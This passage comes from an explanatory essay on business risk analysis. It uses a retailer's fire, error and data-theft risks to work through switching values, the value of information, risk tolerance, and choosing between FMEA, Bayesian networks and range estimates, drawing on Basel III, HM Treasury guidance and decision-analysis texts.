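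The formula solves the problem of comparison but contains no causes, so a bank that strengthens its controls benefits only as its loss record improves. Countries can ignore the loss record by setting the factor to 1 for every bank. The *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an operational risk association, shows that Australia leaves loss history out and Canada includes it. ORX also reports in *Risk measurement modelling beyond AMA* (2024) that many banks see new uses for their old models in daily risk management. That makes sense, because a bank can learn from a model's causes even if nobody can verify its 99.9th percentile.

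The new rules still help with shared causes by requiring a bank to record all losses with a common root cause as one event. For example, if thieves steal customer data and the bank refunds 500 customers €100 each, it records one loss of €50,000. If the bank recorded each refund separately, they would all fall below the €20,000 minimum and the calculation would leave out the theft. The retailer could follow the same rule in its incident log to see how large its worst events are.

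### Losses that a firm has stopped noticing

A firm that focuses on rare disasters can overlook the losses it suffers every week. In *Supply chain chronic losses and risk interdependencies*, Micheli and Vitrano argue that managers underrate these routine losses because they have come to expect them. A senior specialist in supply chain risk told them that companies accept such losses as "the cost of the business" and often don't add them up.

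Micheli and Vitrano studied Aero, a global supplier of bearings and seals with 120 manufacturing units. An earlier team had built a 50-node Bayesian network for it. Experts rated each combination of good or bad quality, timeliness, market share, profit and sustainability from 0 to 1, and the network calculated the expected rating. The earlier team measured a risk's impact as the drop in the expected rating from its usual level when the risk was certain to occur. Micheli and Vitrano instead measured the drop from the level the rating would have if the risk never occurred.

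The change in measure matters most for frequent risks. In the network, Aero has a 90% chance of comparing badly with competitors on price. The earlier measure gives this risk an impact of 2.6%, because the usual level already includes the price problem most of the time and making it certain changes little. The new measure gives an impact of 21%.

Micheli and Vitrano also report a correlation of 0.80 between a risk's probability and the gap between the two measures. That is weak support for their theory about managers, because the gap follows from the definitions. If p is the risk's probability and I is its impact on the new measure, then

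earlier measure = (1 − p) × I / (1 − p × I)

For the price risk, this gives 0.1 × 0.21 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.21) = 2.6%, which matches the study's figure. If two risks have the same I, the more probable one always has the larger gap, regardless of what managers expect or feel.

The new measure is still closer to what a manager needs to know, which is how much the firm would gain by removing the risk. As a share of the rating without the risk, that gain is p × I. It is 19% for price and 2.8% for customer pressure on delivery, the next largest among the risks that have no causes of their own in the network. Multiplying the earlier measure by the probability also ranks price first, but by 2.3 to 1.4, which makes its lead look small. A team that reads only the impact column would miss price's lead.

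The figures are uncertain. The earlier team could not share its confidential probability tables, so Micheli and Vitrano tried nine sets of values and kept the one that best matched the published results. A firm that sells better bearings may also charge a high price deliberately, and the ratings don't measure the cost of that price in money.

The retailer's wrong items fit the argument better. If the finance department budgets €30,000 a year for them and they cost that much, its report shows no loss against the budget. The retailer still loses €300,000 over ten years compared with a warehouse that ships every order correctly.

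## When is a rough estimate good enough to decide on?

A rough estimate is good enough if every plausible value leads to the same decision. The retailer can check this by working out the value at which its decision would change, then asking whether the true figure could plausibly be on the other side.

### The value at which the decision flips

Suppose a scanner would cost a retailer €8,000 a year and prevent 80% of wrong shipments, which cost €15 each. It would save an average of €12 for each error the retailer now makes, so it pays for itself if there are more than 8,000 / 12, or about 670, errors a year. The returns desk counts 2,000. That count would have to be three times too high to change the decision, so the retailer doesn't need a more accurate one.

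The other inputs need the same check. At 2,000 errors a year, the scanner pays for itself if it prevents at least 27% of them, assuming the estimated cost per error is right. If the prevention rate is right instead, each error has to cost more than €5. The supplier's prevention rate of 80% is probably the least reliable figure, and a month's trial would test it on about 170 errors. The scanner would stop paying for itself if the error count, prevention rate and cost per error were each estimated 44% too high.

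Now suppose a fire wall across the warehouse costs €10,000 a year and halves the €6 million loss. It saves €3 million per fire, so it pays if the yearly chance of a fire is above 10,000 / 3,000,000, or 1 in 300. At the managers' figure of 1 in 200, the wall gains €5,000 a year on average. But their estimate is too rough to settle the decision, because they can't rule out 1 in 1,000, where the wall loses €7,000 a year, or 1 in 50, where it gains €50,000.

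A wide range can still be good enough to decide on. The retailer's five guesses about data theft combine to give a yearly loss anywhere from €700 to €1 million if their errors are moderately correlated. If login codes for staff cost €300 a year and halve the chance of a theft, they save more than they cost whenever the yearly loss is above €600. The whole range is above €600, so the retailer should buy them without refining any of the five guesses.

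HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the official guide to judging spending proposals, requires British government departments to do a similar calculation. They must find the "switching value", the point at which an option stops being worth its cost, for at least the preferred option. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a £2 million investment stops being worthwhile if its cost rises to £2,582,000, a margin of 29%. That may be plenty for a fixed quote. But the same guidance suggests raising cost estimates for unusual civil engineering projects by up to 66%, because such projects tend to overrun, and a 29% margin would not cover an increase that large.

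The test depends on an honest range. Finance executives' 80% ranges for stock market returns contained the true return only 36% of the time, so the retailer should widen any range that comes from memory. The team should also write down its range before anyone calculates the flip value. Otherwise, a manager who wants the wall could decide that 1 in 300 is the lowest plausible chance.

### What better information is worth

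When the range includes the flip value, the retailer can decide now or pay to learn more. Information is worth something only if it could change the decision. *The Last Expectation* (2026) traces the theory for weighing this choice to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966.

For the fire wall, suppose the managers consider three possible chances of a fire and give each a weight:

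| Yearly chance of a fire | Weight | Yearly gain from the wall | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | −€7,000 | Don't build |
| 1 in 200 | 50% | €5,000 | Build |
| 1 in 50 | 10% | €50,000 | Build |

The average gain is −€2,800 + €2,500 + €5,000 = €4,700 a year, so without more information the retailer should build the wall. Knowing the true chance of fire would change that decision only if the chance were 1 in 1,000, in which case not building would avoid a loss of €7,000 a year. This has a 40% probability, so knowing the true chance is worth 0.4 × €7,000 = €2,800 a year. A survey of the fire risk can't be worth more than that for this decision.

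The weights are also guesses. With weights of 70%, 25% and 5%, the average chance falls to 1 in 339 and the retailer should no longer build the wall. Perfect information would then be worth €3,750 a year, because it would reveal the cases where the wall is worth its cost. So the most the retailer should spend on learning more is still a few thousand euros a year. If the managers can't agree on any weights, the value of information depends on the decision rule they choose, such as planning for the worst chance in the range. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) is about this problem.

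An electrician's survey would give imperfect information. Suppose it gives a clean report to 90% of buildings with a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, 50% of those with a 1 in 200 chance and 10% of those with a 1 in 50 chance. With the original weights, a clean report lowers the average chance of fire to 1 in 343, so the retailer wouldn't build. The survey is worth €770 a year, or €3,850 over a five-year lease, so the retailer should pay €2,000 for it but not €5,000.

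A slightly less accurate survey would be worthless because the retailer would build the wall whatever the electrician found. If eight in ten of the safest buildings and two in ten of the most dangerous ones got a clean report, the average chance after a clean report would still be just above 1 in 300.

*Decision Analysis for the Professional*, a textbook by McNamee and Celona (2008), describes an electronics company that plans to bid $500,000 for a contract, with an expected profit of $65,000. If it knew its rival's bid, the expected profit would rise to $95,000, so the information is worth $30,000. The whole gain comes from the 15% chance that the rival bids $800,000, in which case the company would bid $700,000 and earn $200,000 more. The company has no ethical way to learn the rival's bid, but knowing its own production costs would be worth up to $20,000, so it spends much less than that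 on building a prototype.

The most valuable fact to learn may be about an option that the firm doesn't plan to choose. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, compare three systems for protecting against an extreme load, such as a flood:

| System | Cost | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €13 million | €5.31 million | €18.31 million |
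| 2 | €15 million | €0.84 million | €15.84 million |
| 3 | €17 million | €0.12 million | €17.12 million |

System 2 is the best choice, but the most valuable single fact to learn is the true strength of system 1. Learning it is worth €459,000, because if system 1 is stronger than expected, the buyer can save €2 million. The cost of a failure is uncertain by about a third, but knowing it exactly is worth only €2,000, since it would change the choice in about 1 case in 100. A tornado diagram of the damage under system 2 would be misleading, because it would show a clear bar for the failure cost and none for the strength of system 1.

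Straub and colleagues also distinguish what a firm can learn from what it can't. Knowing the highest future load would be worth €1.88 million, but no study can reveal it. Similarly, knowing which year the fire will come would be worth nearly €10,000 a year to the retailer, but an electrician can only help estimate the chance of a fire.

### Losses that could end the firm

The threshold of 1 in 300 is based on counting a €6 million fire as no worse than 1,200 payment outages. If the retailer is worth €8 million and has no insurance, Bernoulli's logarithmic rule lowers the threshold to about 1 in 730, because the wall would leave the firm with €5 million after a fire instead of €2 million.

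This also makes the electrician's survey worth nothing. Even a clean report leaves the chance at 1 in 343, well above the new threshold, so the retailer should build the wall whatever the survey finds. The larger the loss relative to the firm's size, the sooner the firm should stop studying the risk and buy protection, whether a wall or insurance.

McNamee and Celona offer a quicker check. A firm's risk tolerance is roughly the largest amount R for which it would accept an even chance of gaining R or losing half of R. One rule of thumb sets it at a sixth of equity, or about €1.3 million for this retailer. The firm then adds a penalty to each expected loss:

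penalty = variance of the yearly loss / (2 × R)

For the outages, the penalty is about €40 a year on an expected loss of €20,000, small enough for the retailer to ignore. For the fire, it is about €67,000 on an expected loss of €30,000. McNamee and Celona warn that the method doesn't suit losses much larger than the risk tolerance, and the fire loss is four and a half times the risk tolerance. An exact version of the same calculation values the fire risk at about €490,000 a year, which no sensible manager would pay. The rule of thumb also comes from large companies, and the three examples McNamee and Celona give are oil and chemical firms in the 1970s. The check is still useful for separating risks the retailer can judge by expected loss alone, such as the outages, from those like the fire, where it has to consider whether it would survive.

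One objection from standard corporate finance is that shareholders who own small stakes in many companies can absorb the loss from a fire at one company, so they should want managers to go by the average. McNamee and Celona reply that employees, suppliers and managers can't spread their risk like this and may demand to be paid for bearing it. The objection is weaker still for a small retailer whose owner has most of their money in the business.

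### Showing the doubt beside the number

The retailer's worksheet gives an expected loss of €30,000 a year for both the fire and the wrong items. One figure comes from a count and the other mostly from judgement, and a manager who sees only the totals can't tell which is which.

The simplest remedy is to give a range. HM Treasury suggests a central estimate with the lowest and highest reasonable values, so the estimate for the fire becomes €30,000 (€6,000 to €120,000). Ranges can change the decision. In one of the Treasury's invented examples, a new pollution-reducing technology is worth £60 million, give or take £20 million, and expanding the existing clean-up team is worth £55 million, give or take £5 million. The analysts prefer the clean-up team because the technology is riskier.

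*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) describes a version for risk matrices in which experts mark a risk with a rectangle instead of a dot. The sides of the rectangle show the ranges of likelihood and impact. The retailer could add its flip value to the same chart. The wall costs €10,000 a year and halves the loss, so it pays for itself wherever likelihood times impact is above €20,000. On logarithmic axes, this threshold is a straight diagonal line. If the whole rectangle lies on one side of the line, the estimate is good enough.

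A full probability distribution also shows how likely each value is. The retailer needs one when it has to choose an amount, such as how much cash to hold for a bad year. But a single percentile can miss the worst risks. The 90th and 99th percentiles of the yearly fire loss are both zero, because only one year in 200 has a fire. The Treasury warns that such figures often miss rare, extreme outcomes. A smooth curve drawn from three guessed weights also makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

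Grading the strength of the evidence is quicker. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, uses the size of each symbol on a matrix to show confidence in its rating. The retailer could mark each figure as "counted", "from similar firms" or "judgement". A grade helps the team decide what to check next. But the team can't calculate with it, and some readers will take "weak evidence" to mean "small risk", so it works best next to a range.

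Kutej and Rass offer the broadest guidance on choosing among such methods. They began with about 370 publications and sorted the methods into five families. Their advice depends on the kind of uncertainty, the data and what the decision maker needs:

- If the decision needs figures to compare, the data are good and most of the uncertainty is random variation, use probability models such as Bayesian networks, and test their assumptions.
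- If it needs figures but knowledge is patchy, combine a probability model with expert judgement and keep the gaps in knowledge visible.
- If data are scarce, use structured expert judgement. Fuzzy methods, or methods that record how much is simply unknown, can supplement it.
- If people mainly need to follow the reasoning, use documented discussion and diagrams.
- If a regulator requires auditable numbers, use probability models with written assumptions.

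One suggested approach for a hospital's power supply is to model component failures with probabilities, because failure records exist. Experts would judge how the backup systems interact, since that differs between hospitals, and a diagram would explain the result to managers. The estimate of the retailer's fire risk similarly combines insurers' claims with judgements about the retailer's own wiring.

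This advice is sensible but untested. Kutej and Rass describe it as conceptual and found few studies that applied several methods to the same risk. Their preference for fuzzy methods where knowledge is vague is also debatable, because a fuzzy score isn't a probability that can be compared with 1 in 300.

### Choosing a method

The retailer should use an FMEA worksheet to find failures, without multiplying the scores, and add a frequency and a cost wherever somebody can supply them. This approach works best for a new process, because there are no records yet and the team doesn't know what to count.

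Where the retailer has counts, it should estimate losses directly, as it did when deciding on the scanner. A Bayesian network would add nothing to that decision.

A Bayesian network is worth building when several failures share a cause or when new evidence keeps arriving. The retailer's suppliers meet both conditions, since they use the same port and each month's deliveries provide new evidence about it. The flip test also applies to leaving out an arrow. If the gas system costs €20,000 a year, the decision to buy it depends on whether the network includes the arrow from the shared power supply. At €5,000, the system is worth buying either way, so the retailer could leave the arrow out.

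Some risks need none of these methods. Talbot describes a team that rates the risk of a minor injury from a leaking kitchen pipe. After checking old incident reports, it raises the rating from "very low" to "low". Either way, the company should call a plumber, because the repair costs little.

### The case against fuller methods

The value of information limits how much time it is reasonable to spend on a fuller method. At €40 an hour, €2,800 buys 70 hours, less than the 96 hours an average hospital FMEA takes. If the wall were a one-year decision, a full study of the fire risk could cost more than an exact answer would be worth. For the scanner, more study of the error count is worth nothing. An FMEA can still justify its hours because it covers a whole process and may find failures that nobody had thought of, benefits that the calculation for a single decision leaves out.

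McNamee and Celona advise starting with a simple analysis, testing which inputs matter and refining only those, until the next refinement would cost more than it is worth. They warn that some analyses are too simple to be useful, while others include so much detail that the firm gives up on the method as slow and expensive.

A fuller method can also make a guess look like a measurement. Kutej and Rass warn that precise probabilities can mislead when data are sparse. If the retailer guesses that the chance of a fire starting is 1 in 20 and the chance of the sprinklers failing is 1 in 10, it can enter both guesses in a Bayesian network. The software may then print 0.500%, which looks more reliable than the guesses themselves. Rough methods have this problem too, since an RPN of 56 also looks like a measurement.

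Governments have had the same problem. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* found that decision makers still put too much weight on the ratio of benefits to costs, and that the Treasury's own guidance was too long and complicated. The Treasury promised to match the detail of an analysis to the cost and complexity of the project. Under the 2026 edition of the Green Book, officials should not reject a proposal just because its ratio is below a set threshold, but they must give a switching value for the preferred option, however rough the estimates are. For the retailer's fire wall, that takes one line in the worksheet: "pays if the chance of a fire is above 1 in 300 a year".
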